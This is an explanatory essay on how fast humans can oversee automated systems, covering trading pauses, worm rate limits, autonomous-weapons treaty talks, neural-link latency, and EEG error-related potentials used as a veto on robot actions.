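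Every slow session must have been more efficient than every fast one, because the reported significance level of 2.9 percent is 1 in 35, and there are 35 ways to divide seven ranked sessions into a group of four and a group of three. But there were only seven sessions, the students had no trading experience, and half of the traders were human, far more than on a modern exchange. The researchers expect that the market would become more efficient again if robots made 90 percent of the trades.

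The experiment supports delays of several seconds in markets where many people still trade by hand. On an exchange where almost all orders come from programs, such delays would help few people and leave everyone trading at older prices. The experiment does not support batch auctions every tenth of a second, because the fast robots acted at that pace.

### Who can make everyone wait

An exchange can slow all its traders because every order has to pass through its matching engine. When trading is paused, the engine makes no trades, so the exchange doesn't have to catch and punish traders who ignore the pause. Traders accept this because they want access to the other buyers and sellers there.

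An exchange has that power only over its own trading. As the New York exchange found in 2010, traders can take their orders elsewhere unless a regulator makes every exchange stop. Regulators have the same problem between countries. Duffy warned the House subcommittee that US limits on high-frequency trading could drive it to Europe. He was defending some of his own customers, but the warning is plausible for contracts that firms can easily trade in another country.

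A network owner has a similar power over the machines on that network. Slammer's infected machines sent about 4,000 copies a second on average. If every network had limited each machine to 40 new addresses a second, the worm would have taken about 100 times as long to find each victim, and its doubling time would have risen from 8.5 seconds to about 14 minutes. Administrators would have had time to discuss a filter. Such a limit can work without the attacker's agreement because the worm spreads through the defenders' equipment. But it doesn't slow an attacker's machines on someone else's network, and it can hinder legitimate programs that need to contact many addresses quickly.

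In war, the two sides share no such equipment. A missile doesn't pass through anything that could hold it for five seconds, so the defenders can only detect it earlier or start shooting sooner. To slow both sides, governments have to agree on a rule and keep to it even when breaking it might win a battle.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

In November 2026 the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, agreed in Geneva to draft rules on autonomous weapons. They left open whether the rules would be binding. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that they could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

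More than 100 countries had wanted a new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had pushed to negotiate a treaty within a year. But the convention works by consensus, and Russia objected. These details come from Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report. The talks will now continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

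An exchange can impose a pause without asking its traders, but consensus among 128 countries is hard to reach even when almost all of them agree. If each country had a 99 percent chance of accepting a text, independently of the others, the chance that all of them accepted it would be only 28 percent.

The case for limits is partly the same as for the two trading firms. Countries might prefer to keep people in these decisions but fear that their rivals won't, and a rule that all of them followed would remove that fear. Automated forces also pose a danger like the one on 6 May 2010. If two countries' forces start reacting to each other, the fighting could grow before either government understands how it began, and there is no equivalent of an exchange to stop them both. Requiring human approval would make each side pause.

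Waiting for approval would leave a ship defenseless against a fast missile, which is a good reason to exempt missile defenses from limits, as US policy already exempts them from its senior review. This doesn't justify rejecting all limits, because a country planning an attack usually chooses when to begin and so more often has time to wait for a person. Some attacks leave less time because the target may move away. An enemy may also jam the radio link to a drone, and a drone that needs approval for each shot then can't fire, while an unrestricted one can keep fighting.

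Checking compliance may be the hardest part. Patriot and Aegis can both run with or without human approval of each shot, so an inspector examining the launchers can't tell which mode the crew will choose in a war. A country could also install different software after the inspectors leave. Limits on where a weapon may operate, or for how long, would be easier to check, because other countries can sometimes see where a weapon went but not whether a person approved the shot.

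## How much delay a neural link could remove

When nobody can delay the machines, people could try to respond faster. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave this as a reason to develop neural links. In 2019 it funded six organizations to build wearable devices that read brain signals and send signals back, for uses such as controlling drone swarms and active cyber defenses. Al Emondi, who managed the program, expected conflicts to unfold on timelines "too short for humans to effectively manage with current technology alone", according to DARPA's *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019). He hoped a link would let commanders "remain meaningfully involved".

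The think tank RAND listed faster command-and-control decisions among the possible military benefits of brain-computer interfaces, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD Needs New Policies, Ethics for Brain-Computer Links* (2020). OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, which develops these interfaces, because it expects them to give people "a more direct way to express intent" (OpenAI, *Investing in Merge Labs*).

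Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, worries that people communicate too slowly for AI. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 that a conversation with a person would be "like talking to a tree" for an AI that exchanges trillions of bits a second (*Transcript for Elon Musk*). In September 2026 he said that faster human communication would improve the alignment between people and machines, according to 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026).

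Musk's argument is about bandwidth, the number of bits a person can send per second. More bandwidth would help with replies that take a long time to express, such as a description of which drones in a swarm to spare. But a veto needs only one bit, and a person would still have to decide before sending it, however high the bandwidth. Emondi's argument is about latency, so it bears more directly on whether people can respond fast enough to take part in these loops.

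### One choice of 450 milliseconds

Suppose an operator takes 450 ms to make a simple choice: 60 ms to sense the signal, 300 ms to decide and 90 ms to press a button. A link could deliver the signal straight to the brain and read the decision before the hand moves. The time it saves is

saving = sensing time avoided + moving time avoided − delay of the link

A perfect link with no delay would save 60 + 90 = 150 ms. The operator would still need 300 ms to decide.

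People spend more time outside the decision itself when a task is harder. The careful guard in the earlier example spent 440 ms sensing and moving, but probably used much of that time to take in a complicated picture. A neural link that sent the same picture to the brain would not obviously make it easier to take in.

### Reading a decision before the foot moves

A German driving experiment, published by Stefan Haufe and colleagues in 2011, shows how much time a computer can save by detecting an intention early. Some of the same researchers describe it in a later review, *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues, 2016). Eighteen people drove a simulator at 100 km/h, 20 meters behind a computer-controlled car. Every 20 to 40 seconds the car in front braked hard, and the drivers had to brake at once to avoid a crash. The researchers recorded EEG from 64 places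 on the scalp and muscle activity from the right leg.

Three overlapping brain responses followed the flash of the brake lights: one from seeing it, one from recognizing its importance, and one from preparing to move the leg. In MIT Technology Review's *Someday Your Brain Could Brake for You* (2011), Haufe says that none of these responses is specific to braking, but that together they indicate a sudden emergency. A program learned to distinguish this combination from brain activity during normal driving.

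The researchers estimated that a braking system using these signals would act about 130 ms before the driver could, shortening the stopping distance at that speed by 3.66 meters. Co-author Benjamin Blankertz told Scientific American's *Fast Brake* that the drivers took 660 ms on average to react, so the system saved about a fifth of their reaction time. The system used signals from leg muscles as well as the brain, so a device that read only the brain might save less. The researchers later repeated the experiment with 20 people in a real car on a closed track, and the signals again revealed the braking early.

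At its best setting, the system would have braked by mistake almost twice an hour, according to Science News. That is small compared with the experiment's roughly 120 emergencies an hour. But if an ordinary driver has to brake that hard once in 50 hours, it would brake by mistake almost 100 times for every real emergency. A sudden stop on a busy road can itself cause a crash.

Reading the signals even earlier could make this worse. Blankertz pointed out that a driver may prepare to brake and then decide to swerve, and that the researchers could not tell from the signals when the decision became final. The driver can still change their mind while their foot is moving, so a link that skips that movement removes a last chance to cancel the action.

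A later simulator study, *Detection of Driver Braking Intention Using EEG Signals During Simulated Driving* (Nguyen and Chung, 2019), reports a much larger gain. It reports detecting the intention to brake about 600 ms before drivers braked, with 91 percent accuracy among ten people. If these drivers reacted about as fast as Haufe's, the detection came within 100 ms of the start of the emergency. The brain has barely registered the hazard by then, so the program was probably detecting that something had happened rather than the driver's decision to brake.

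In 2011, some cars already braked without waiting for the driver when their sensors detected an imminent collision. Even with the 130 ms saved, Haufe's drivers needed about 530 ms, so a car that recognizes the danger by itself can start braking much sooner.

### Delivering information without the eyes

A link could also save time by getting information to the operator sooner. Part of this saving is possible without a connection to the brain. *Optimizing electrotactile stimulation intensity for responses under cognitive load* compared reactions to a visual signal with reactions to a weak electric current on the skin. The median reaction time was 360 ms for the visual signal and 329 ms for the current, a saving of about 30 ms.

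Sending a signal straight to the brain may be slower than sending it through the senses. Caldwell, Cronin and colleagues (2019), in *Direct stimulation of somatosensory cortex results in slower reaction times*, stimulated the part of the brain that handles touch and found that people reacted later than they did to an ordinary touch on the skin. This may be because the brain is used to signals that arrive in a natural pattern, and better stimulation might close the gap.

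Both experiments used a single simple signal, but an operator usually needs more than that. A warship's crew could learn from a buzz that something had changed, but they would still have to look at a display to see whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

### The delay of the link itself

A link has to collect brain signals, filter them and work out what they mean. Emondi compared a slow link to a film whose voices are out of sync with the picture, according to AFCEA.

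*SONIC*, a 2025 preprint, tested an implant made by Paradromics in sheep. The researchers played rapid sequences of tones, and a program identified them from activity in the part of the brain that processes sound. The implant transmitted more than 200 bits a second with a total delay of 56 ms, and more than 100 bits a second with a delay of 11 ms. Paradromics puts the delay within the system at 6 ms, also at more than 100 bits a second.

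An implant has turned a person's attempted speech into a synthetic voice within 10 ms, according to the 2026 review *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces*. The user had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually paralyzes the muscles, and could hear the voice soon enough to adjust it while trying to speak.

These figures measure the time from a brain signal to the computer's output. They don't include the time a person takes to decide what to say, and the sheep had no decision to make. A decoder may also need a longer stretch of signal to detect a veto reliably, because a mistaken veto could stop a missile defense, whereas a wrong tone in a test does no harm.

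The table applies the best of these savings to the 450 ms choice. It assumes that each device works without errors and that the implant can read a decision at the moment the operator makes it.

| Signal arrives through | Response leaves through | Sensing | Deciding | Moving or decoding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | Hand | 60 ms | 300 ms | 90 ms | 450 ms |
| Skin | Hand | 30 ms | 300 ms | 90 ms | 420 ms |
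| Eyes | Implant | 60 ms | 300 ms | 11 ms | 371 ms |
| Skin | Implant | 30 ms | 300 ms | 11 ms | 341 ms |
| Perfect link | Perfect link | 0 ms | 300 ms | 0 ms | 300 ms |

Faster decoding can therefore do little more to shorten the response. Cutting an implant's delay from 11 ms to zero would reduce the total response time by about 3 percent or less.

### What 150 milliseconds would change

Even a perfect link would not help a human trader win a race. Races in London were often decided by 10 microseconds or less, and the 300 ms that would remain is 30,000 times as long. The fastest implant's 6 ms delay is 600 times as long, so a trader using it would lose even if they could decide instantly.

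Suppose a ship's gun has 2 seconds to destroy a missile but can't fire until an operator approves. If the operator presses a button, the gun has 1.55 seconds left to fire. With a perfect neural link it has 1.7 seconds, a gain of 0.15 seconds, or 7.5 percent of the original 2 seconds. The link would save the ship only if the gun needs between 1.55 and 1.7 seconds to hit the missile. For a manual decision that takes 15 seconds, as on the Navy ships that Prengaman and colleagues described, the link would save 1 percent of the time.

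Blocking the Slammer worm's traffic 150 ms sooner would have left about 1.2 percent fewer machines infected, since infections doubled every 8.5 seconds. A link could help more against the simulated flash worm, which reached 95 percent of its victims in 510 ms. A person who responded after 300 ms instead of 450 could in theory save many machines. But a program would have to recognize the worm at the first infection and show the person a single button that blocked it everywhere, and such a program could also block the worm without waiting for the person.

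### Detecting threats from brain signals

The military has already tested a system that uses EEG to help people spot threats. Software picked out possible targets in images from a 120-megapixel camera, and an operator looked at them while wearing an EEG cap that recorded a distinctive brain response to threats, according to HRL's *DARPA Announces Success of Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System (CT2WS)* (2011).

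Without an operator or radar, the camera and software produced 810 false alarms an hour, some from swaying branches. With an operator wearing the cap, the number fell to five, according to DARPA's *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors* (2012). The complete system recognized 91 percent of targets. DARPA tested it in desert in Arizona, tropical terrain in Hawaii and open country in California.

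The fall from 810 to five shows how much a person's judgment can add to a machine's, at least with the image software of the time. The published figures don't compare the cap with a button, so they don't show whether the cap itself helped. There were 2,304 target events an hour, or one every 1.6 seconds on average, and the careful guard, at 780 ms a decision, could keep up by hand. A cap may still be less tiring than thousands of button presses. The test was about sorting many images accurately, and the figures don't include how quickly the system raised an alarm.

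### Shortening the decision

Deciding takes two-thirds of the 450 ms, so any much larger saving has to come from there. A link could read the evidence building up in the brain before the person decides. In the drift-diffusion model, this amounts to lowering the threshold, which saves time but causes more errors, as it did for the hasty guard. A clearer picture is a better way to save time. Doubling the drift saved the careful guard about 255 ms with no extra errors, which is more than a perfect link would save, and it requires only a better camera or display.

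A computer could also predict what the operator will decide. Jin (2026) reports in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* that Neuralink has demonstrated a cursor that jumps straight to the target the user seems to want, without the user steering it across the screen. The company trained a model on brain recordings from more than 50,000 hours of implant use. It also reported a record cursor-control speed of 11.32 bits a second, which it says is faster than most people without a disability.

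The jumping cursor mainly saves movement time, because the user still chooses the target. If the cursor lands in the wrong place, the user sees this and tries again. To save decision time, a model would have to act before the operator had chosen anything, based on the situation and the operator's past actions.

Such a model would be least reliable in unusual cases, which are the main reason to have a person there. Suppose it matches the operator's choice in 99 percent of ordinary cases but only 60 percent of unusual ones, and one case in 100 is unusual. It would then agree with the operator 98.6 percent of the time overall, yet choose differently from the operator in 40 percent of the unusual cases. A model that acts without waiting for the operator is also a rule set in advance, and no longer a neural link in any useful sense.

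### Several brains at once

Combining brain signals from several people can make a fast reading more reliable. Researchers can average the signals, feed them all into one program, or decode each person's signals separately and take a vote. Voting often works best, according to *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation*.

In one experiment, it took only 120 ms to detect from a group's combined EEG that something had appeared on a screen, while people needed 332 ms to respond by hand. But the EEG was right about 85 percent of the time, compared with almost 100 percent for responses by hand, according to *Collaborative Brain-Computer Interface for Aiding Decision-Making*. The task also required no judgment about what had appeared. In a second experiment, where people had to tell faces from cars, a system that combined six people's signals was right 78 percent of the time, compared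 with 65 percent for a single brain and 92 percent for ordinary responses.

More recent systems combine brain signals with people's ordinary answers. *Anytime collaborative brain–computer interfaces for enhancing perceptual group decision-making* (Bhattacharyya, Valeriani and colleagues, 2021) reports faster and more accurate group decisions in two realistic military tasks. The system can give an answer as soon as the quickest member has voted, and the answer improves the longer the group can wait. This removes the wait for slower colleagues, but not the time the quickest member takes to decide.

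Groups can also save time without a neural link. If five hasty guards are each wrong 18 percent of the time and vote by pressing buttons, the majority is wrong only about 4 percent of the time, which is slightly better than one careful guard. The group answers in about 560 ms instead of the careful guard's 780 ms. This saves 220 ms, compared with 150 ms for a perfect link.

However, the calculation assumes that the guards make mistakes independently. If all five see the same false report, as the crew of the Vincennes did, a vote makes the wrong answer more likely to win. The owner also has to pay five people, and it becomes harder to hold any one of them responsible for the result.

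### The windows in which a link would help

If every choice took exactly 450 ms by hand and 300 ms with a perfect link, the link would change the result only when the operator had between 300 and 450 ms to respond. With less time, both responses would be late, and with more time, both would be in time.

Real response times vary, so these limits are not exact. The table shows how often the careful guard would respond in time with and without a link that saves 150 ms. The shares come from the drift-diffusion model, with the time for sensing and moving held constant.

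| Time available | In time by hand | In time with the link |
|---|---|---|
| 300 ms | 0% | 0% |
| 500 ms | 1% | 36% |
| 650 ms | 36% | 65% |
| 1,000 ms | 85% | 92% |
| 2,000 ms | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The link makes a large difference when a person has between about 400 and 800 ms to act, as in the earlier example of a supervisor with 650 ms to stop a machine. Stock exchange races are far too short for the link to help, and most decisions about aircraft, intruders and software patches give people many times longer.

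A rocket-propelled grenade fired at a vehicle from 100 meters away falls within the range, since it arrives in about half a second. But the vehicle's defenses need part of that time to destroy it, and a soldier inside is unlikely to know anything about the grenade that the radar hasn't detected. A link is more useful when a person can recognize a mistake at a glance and the machine can't, such as when a robot arm reaches for the wrong object.

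Even then, the designer could often make the robot 150 ms slower, which would give a person with an ordinary button the same chance to stop it. The link has an advantage only if the delay would do harm, or if the robot makes so many movements that the extra time adds up. At 10,000 movements a day, a delay of 150 ms per movement totals 25 minutes.

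## Error-related potentials: the brain's response to a seen mistake

When a person watches a robot arm reach for the wrong object, their brain usually responds within half a second. This response is an error-related potential (ErrP), a brief change in brain activity after a person makes or sees an error. People produce it without training or trying to, so a neural link might be able to use it as a veto.

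### How averaging reveals the waveform

Researchers usually record ErrPs with EEG. The signal is strongest along the midline of the scalp, at the crown and slightly in front of it. It probably comes from the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner side of each half of the brain. Researchers can only infer the source from EEG, because many different patterns of brain activity would produce the same voltages on the scalp. *On the relationship between anxiety and error monitoring* lists several other regions that may contribute.

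An ErrP measures only a few microvolts (millionths of a volt), and other brain activity easily hides it. Suppose it peaks at 3 microvolts, while everything else varies randomly with a standard deviation of 10. Nobody could see the peak in a single recording. But if researchers line up many recordings at the moment of the error and average them, much of the random part cancels out:

remaining noise = (noise in one recording) / √(number of recordings)

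Averaging 100 recordings reduces the noise to 1 microvolt, and the peak stands out. Researchers then subtract the average for correct actions to remove the brain's ordinary response to movement on a screen. Published ErrP waveforms are usually the result of this subtraction, and are much cleaner than a recording of the response to one mistake.

### Whose mistake it was

Holroyd and Coles (2002) report in *The Neural Basis of Human Error Processing* that the brain's response to a person's own slip begins as the person makes the wrong movement and peaks about 80 ms later, too soon for them to have seen the result.

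If people can't tell on their own that they were wrong, the response comes when they find out. Holroyd and Coles describe an experiment in which people pressed a button when they thought one second had passed, and later learned whether they had been close enough. Negative feedback produced an ErrP whether people saw, heard or felt it. The response also occurs when people watch someone else make a mistake.

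In *You Are Wrong!* (2005), Ferrez and Millán tested whether the response also appears when a person gives the right command and the machine gets it wrong. Three people pressed a left or right key to fill one of two bars on a screen. Filling a bar represented a robot moving to that side of a room. At each step, the wrong bar had a 20 percent chance of growing. These errors produced ErrPs, with a negative peak at about 270 ms and a positive one between 350 and 450 ms, though one person had no clear negative peak.

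A program trained on each person's other recordings recognized 79.9 percent of the errors (its sensitivity) and 82.4 percent of the correct steps (its specificity).

Ferrez and Millán also considered a brain-controlled device that reads 80 percent of commands correctly. At the detection rates above, canceling every flagged command would remove 16 of the 20 wrong commands in every 100, and 14 of the 80 right ones. About 94 percent of the remaining 70 would be right. If there were only two possible commands, the device could instead carry out the other one whenever the detector flagged an error, but only 82 in 100 would then be right, up from 80 without the detector.

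In *Error-Related EEG Potentials Generated During Simulated Brain–Computer Interaction* (Ferrez and Millán, 2008), five people used keys to move a cursor toward a target up to three steps away. The cursor moved one second after each key press, so that brain activity from the press would not mix with the response to the result. Again, 20 percent of the moves went the wrong way. The participants came back about three months later, and a program trained on the first day's recordings still recognized 79 percent of errors and 83.5 percent of correct moves.

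The program could have been detecting eye movements, which also create voltages on the scalp and may be larger when a cursor goes astray. But the responses were very similar for left and right targets, which makes this unlikely. The small number of participants is a bigger weakness.

The table shows the timings that Ferrez and Millán give for each kind of mistake.

| Event | Clock starts at | Main peaks |
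|---|---|---|
| A person slips | The wrong movement | Negative at 80 ms, positive at 200–500 ms |
| A person learns that a choice was wrong | The feedback | Negative at 250 ms |
| A person sees someone else slip | The other person's movement | Negative at 250 ms |
| A machine misreads a person's command | The machine's visible action | Positive at 200 ms, negative at 250 ms, positive at 320 ms, negative at 450 ms |

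The timings for machine errors have replicated fairly well. In *Hybrid brain-computer interface using error-related potential and reinforcement learning* (2025), Fidêncio, Grün and colleagues had people play a snake game that they believed they were controlling by imagining hand movements. The snake turned the wrong way 5 percent of the time, and the response peaked at 200, 252 and 348 ms.

The 80 ms figure for slips doesn't apply to supervisors, who have to see the machine's mistake first. ErrPs are also usually smaller when people only watch a device, as supervisors do, than when they control it.

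### What the response means

An early theory was that the brain compares the movement a person intended with the one they made, and that the ErrP reflects the mismatch. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, a review about people who oversee automated systems, challenges this theory because similar waves also appear after feedback and after correct responses, when the movement matched the intention.

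Holroyd and Coles proposed that the response signals that an outcome is "worse than expected". In monkeys, brain cells that release dopamine fire less when an expected reward doesn't arrive. They suggested that a similar drop in people reaches the anterior cingulate cortex, produces the ErrP and helps the brain adjust behavior. This would explain the different timings, because the response would come at the first sign that something was going worse than expected. A person can sense a slip of the finger at once, but learns of a bad time estimate only from feedback.

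Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen (2004), in *The Neural Basis of Error Detection*, propose instead that the signal reflects conflict between two responses. In a common test, people press a key to show which way the middle arrow in a row points, while the arrows around it may point the other way. Someone who answers too quickly may press the wrong key just before the brain finishes working out the right answer, and the two responses then compete.

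The theory makes the surprising prediction that a slip should produce a larger ErrP when all the arrows agree. *Monitoring of language selection errors in switching* explains that the correct response then builds up more strongly after the mistake. Yeung and colleagues report an experiment that confirmed their theory's predictions, but *Updating the relationship of the Ne/ERN to task-related behavior* describes later results as mixed. The theory also has difficulty explaining responses to feedback and machine errors. A person who sees a cursor go the wrong way has already pressed the right key and has no obvious second response competing with it.

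Surprise could also cause the response, because rare events tend to produce a negative wave at about 200 ms and a positive one at about 300 ms. To test this, Ferrez and Millán raised the cursor's error rate to 50 percent, making wrong moves as common as right ones. The response kept its shape and timing but became smaller. Rarity therefore seems to strengthen the response but not to be its only cause, although participants may still have expected the cursor to obey them.

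*On Error-Related Potentials During Sensorimotor-Based Brain-Computer Interface* (Bevilacqua, Perdikis and Millán, 2020) reports an experiment in which ten people used a spelling program that they thought they were controlling by imagining movements. Error-related potentials appeared even when a bar on the screen showed each command building up, which could warn participants of a coming mistake. A detector of these potentials was right 74 percent of the time with the bar and 78 percent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

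Bevilacqua and colleagues conclude that the response mainly reflects a mismatch between what a person wants and what the machine does. That is plausible, but a study of ten people could easily miss a real effect of surprise. For one participant, accuracy was 89 percent without the bar and 61 percent with it.

For machine errors, the evidence fits "worse than expected" or "different from what I wanted" better than it fits conflict or surprise alone. In either case the response depends on what the person believes. A crew member on the Vincennes who thought a fighter was diving at the ship would probably have had no such response when the captain fired. (Whether a response this early counts as a person's judgment is a separate question.)

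### Why one response is hard to detect

A device that has to stop a machine must recognize the response from a single noisy recording, because it can't wait to average 100 mistakes. It also has to record enough of the signal first. Ferrez and Millán's program used the signal from 150 to 650 ms after each move, so it could not have given a result before 650 ms. By comparison, the hasty guard in the earlier examples presses a button after 560 ms on average.

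Detection also works considerably better for some people than for others. In Ferrez and Millán's first experiment, the program caught 87 percent of errors for one person and 74 percent for another. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) used recordings from 12 people who had watched a robot, and for some of them the detector did only slightly better than chance. Fidêncio and colleagues excluded nine of their 30 participants, eight because of disturbances in the recordings and one for moving too much. An employer would have to give people whose signals can't be detected reliably another way to object.

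When errors are rare, there are also few examples to train the detector on. When nine people typed numbers that a computer read out, they mistyped less than 4 percent of the keys. A detector that caught 69 percent of these mistakes also flagged almost half of the correct keystrokes.

The other problem is false alarms. At the 2008 detection rates, if one action in five were wrong, about 55 percent of alarms would be real. If only 10 actions in 1,000 were wrong, the same detector would catch about 8 of them and wrongly flag 163 correct actions, so fewer than 5 percent of its alarms would be real. Rare errors tend to produce larger responses, which should make them somewhat easier to detect.

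The detector also needs the time when the mistake became visible. That time is exact when a cursor jumps one step, but not when a robot arm gradually drifts off course. Even when it is exact, the delay before the brain's response varies, and Bevilacqua and colleagues got a sharper average after shifting individual recordings to line up their peaks. Without a starting time, a detector has to keep checking. If it checked once a second with a specificity of 83.5 percent, it would raise about 594 false alarms an hour.

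### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

By 2014, researchers had detected single ErrPs in many experiments, often with 70 to 80 percent accuracy. Most of these experiments had few participants, and in many the researchers analyzed the recordings only afterwards.

In a harder test, Wyman and Hirshfield (2026), in *ERP-XTTN*, compared five detection programs on three-electrode recordings from people whose data had not been used to train them. They filtered the signal using only past data, as a live system must. Many earlier studies used filters that draw on later parts of the recording, which can make a detector look better than it would be in use.

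They measured the chance that a program scores a randomly chosen error higher than a randomly chosen correct action, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best program reached 0.87 for people's own slips, and 0.86 and 0.79 on two sets of recordings in which people responded to a machine's feedback. If the scores for errors and correct actions follow bell curves of equal width, 0.86 corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 78 percent each. Ferrez and Millán's program did no worse, but it had been trained on the same people it was tested on.

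The programs needed less than 3 ms to compute an answer, but they first had to collect 800 ms of brain activity after each event.

Wyman and Hirshfield also examined their program's mistakes. The errors it missed had produced weak responses, and its false alarms resembled real ErrPs but were smaller. That resemblance doesn't show that people had seen something wrong, because a program that searches for a particular shape will flag recordings with that shape.

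*Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, July 2026) reports higher accuracy. Twelve people watched a computer-controlled figure move through a maze. At each junction an arrow showed the recommended direction, and participants pressed a button if they saw the figure go the wrong way. In some conditions a tone, a vibration or both also indicated whether the move was right, and these cues either agreed with what people saw or contradicted it. The detector used one electrode and learned from each participant's own recordings.

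| Cues | Accuracy when cues agreed | Accuracy when added cues conflicted with sight |
|---|---|---|
| Sight only | 81.7% | – |
| Sight and sound | 88.1% | 82.1% |
| Sight and touch | 89.9% | 86.3% |
| Sight, sound and touch | 91.2% | 86.5% |

Conflicting cues lowered accuracy by about 4 to 6 percentage points. The gain from agreeing cues would be hard to get in practice, because a machine can play the "wrong move" tone at the right time only if it has already detected that the move is wrong.

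The way Liu and colleagues lined up the recordings is a more serious problem. For errors, they used the brain activity around the button press. For correct moves, which involved no button press, they used activity around the figure's arrival at the junction, which was also when any tone or vibration came. The detector could therefore have learned to tell a button press from a tone or vibration.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the button press may have contributed, but they point out that the average response was strongest where ErrPs normally appear and didn't show the one-sided pattern typical of a hand movement. The recordings therefore probably contain ErrPs, but this evidence doesn't show how much of the detector's accuracy came from them. The detector also used brain activity up to 400 ms after the press, so in a working system the button would have stopped the machine before the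 detector could.

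## Error potentials as a veto on machine actions

Detecting an ErrP usually takes longer than pressing a button, but some people can't press one and others have their hands full. *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*, by Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues, describes how researchers in Boston let people correct a moving robot with this brain signal alone in 2017. Each person wore an EEG cap, sat half a meter from an industrial robot called Baxter, and watched it reach for one of two targets.

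### Correcting a robot's choice

Each trial had five steps:

1. A light shows the person whether the left or the right target is correct.
2. The robot picks a target at random, with a 70 percent chance of choosing correctly, and moves its arm sideways toward it.
3. The arm releases a switch as it leaves the table, which tells the program exactly when the movement began.
4. The program collects 800 ms of brain activity, then takes 10 to 30 ms to decide whether it contains an ErrP.
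5. If it does, the robot switches to the other target. Otherwise it carries on.

Twelve people took part, without any training or screening. Seven only watched, and their recordings helped the researchers design the program. The other five could correct the robot, but the researchers left out one who had been meditating during the task, so the main results come from four people.

When the researchers later reanalyzed these recordings using all of each person's data, the program was right 64 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent by chance. It did worse during the experiment, when it had fewer trials to learn from. With only two targets, the robot ends up at the correct one exactly when the program is right, so at 64 percent accuracy it would have succeeded less often than a robot that ignored the person, which was right 70 percent of the time. This may be because the researchers had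 set the program to treat a missed error as worse than a false alarm, since a missed error could injure someone.

A second signal looked more promising, but the researchers analyzed it only afterwards, so the robot never acted on it. When the program misread the person's first response, the person saw the robot disobey, and their brain responded again, about twice as strongly. On trials where the robot's first choice was correct, the program could recognize this second response with up to 87 percent accuracy, compared with 58 percent by chance. A working system wouldn't know which trials those were. Across all trials, accuracy was 74 percent, which would make the robot only slightly more reliable than with no brain signal.

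### The time budget

The table follows the veto from the moment the mistake becomes visible. It assumes the machine needs 50 ms to halt, as in the earlier example of a supervisor stopping a machine.

| Event | Time after the mistake becomes visible |
|---|---|
| Main peaks of the ErrP | 200–450 ms |
| Recording ends | 800 ms |
| Program has a result | 810–830 ms |
| Machine halts | 860–880 ms |
| Machine halts if the careful guard presses a button | 830 ms |
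| Machine halts if the hasty guard presses a button | 610 ms |

The supervisor in that example had 650 ms to respond, so the brain signal would always be too late.

Faster computers would save at most 30 ms, because nearly all the delay comes from recording. A shorter recording would save more, but the response lasts until about 450 ms, and cutting it off earlier would leave the program less data to distinguish it from other brain activity.

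Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues (2021) timed the hand and the brain signal in the same people. In *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators*, 13 people started a robot arm with a joystick and let go if they thought the arm would hit an obstacle, such as a wine glass. A program detected the ErrP an average of 760 ms after they let go. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers had trained the program on the half second after the release, so it could hardly have been much faster. Still, a robot that responded to the joystick could have stopped well before one that relied on the brain signal.

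The brain signal lets a person object without doing anything deliberate. A worker holding a heavy part could keep both hands on it, and someone who is paralyzed could correct a robot arm without moving. They still have to pay attention, because someone whose mind has wandered won't see the mistake.

An ErrP veto also may not work for everyone who needs it. Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and colleagues (2020), in *Online asynchronous detection of error-related potentials*, tested a detector on eight people with spinal cord injuries and eight without. The detector was trained on other people's recordings, so participants didn't need a long calibration first. It caught 47 percent of errors for the injured participants and 56 percent for the others. Four of the eight injured participants showed no clear ErrP. The researchers suspect that the injury wasn't the cause, since the other four had responses like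 those of uninjured people.

### Adding muscle signals

In a 2018 follow-up, *Plug-and-Play Supervisory Control Using Muscle and Brain Signals*, DelPreto, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues used the brain signal only to pause a robot and hand gestures to correct it. Seven people supervised the robot as it carried a power drill to one of three targets on a mock aircraft body. If the program detected an ErrP, the robot stopped and lit a lamp at its chosen target. The person then flicked their right hand left or right to move the light to the correct target, and electrodes on the forearms picked up the gesture. The robot went ahead after 3.5 seconds without another gesture. People could also interrupt it with a gesture at any time, so they could catch errors the brain signal had missed.

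The robot's first choice was correct in 69.5 percent of trials, and its final choice in 97.3 percent. This was far better than the 2017 result. Neither program had been trained on the person using it.

Most of the improvement probably came from the gestures, but the experiment had no condition with gestures alone, so we can't tell how much the brain signal added. The brain signal doesn't seem to have saved time. Trials in which the robot stopped for an ErrP and the person then chose a new target took 8.2 seconds longer than undisturbed ones, while trials that the person interrupted with a gesture took 5.6 seconds longer. The gesture detector wasn't quick either, needing about 1.1 seconds from the start of a movement, but it was dependable. It made only 17 false detections in more than five hours, or about one every 18 minutes.

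Detectors that check continuously for ErrPs raise far more false alarms. In *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials* (Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz, 2019), 15 people steered a robot arm that sometimes stopped responding to them. A program checked the latest 450 ms of brain activity every 18 ms and reported an error if two checks in a row passed a threshold. It caught 70 percent of the errors and raised no false alarm in 86.8 percent of the correct trials. Those trials lasted about two seconds, which works out to roughly four false alarms a minute while the robot was moving. The researchers hid the false alarms from participants to keep the experiment running smoothly, so nobody had to work with a robot that repeatedly stopped by mistake.

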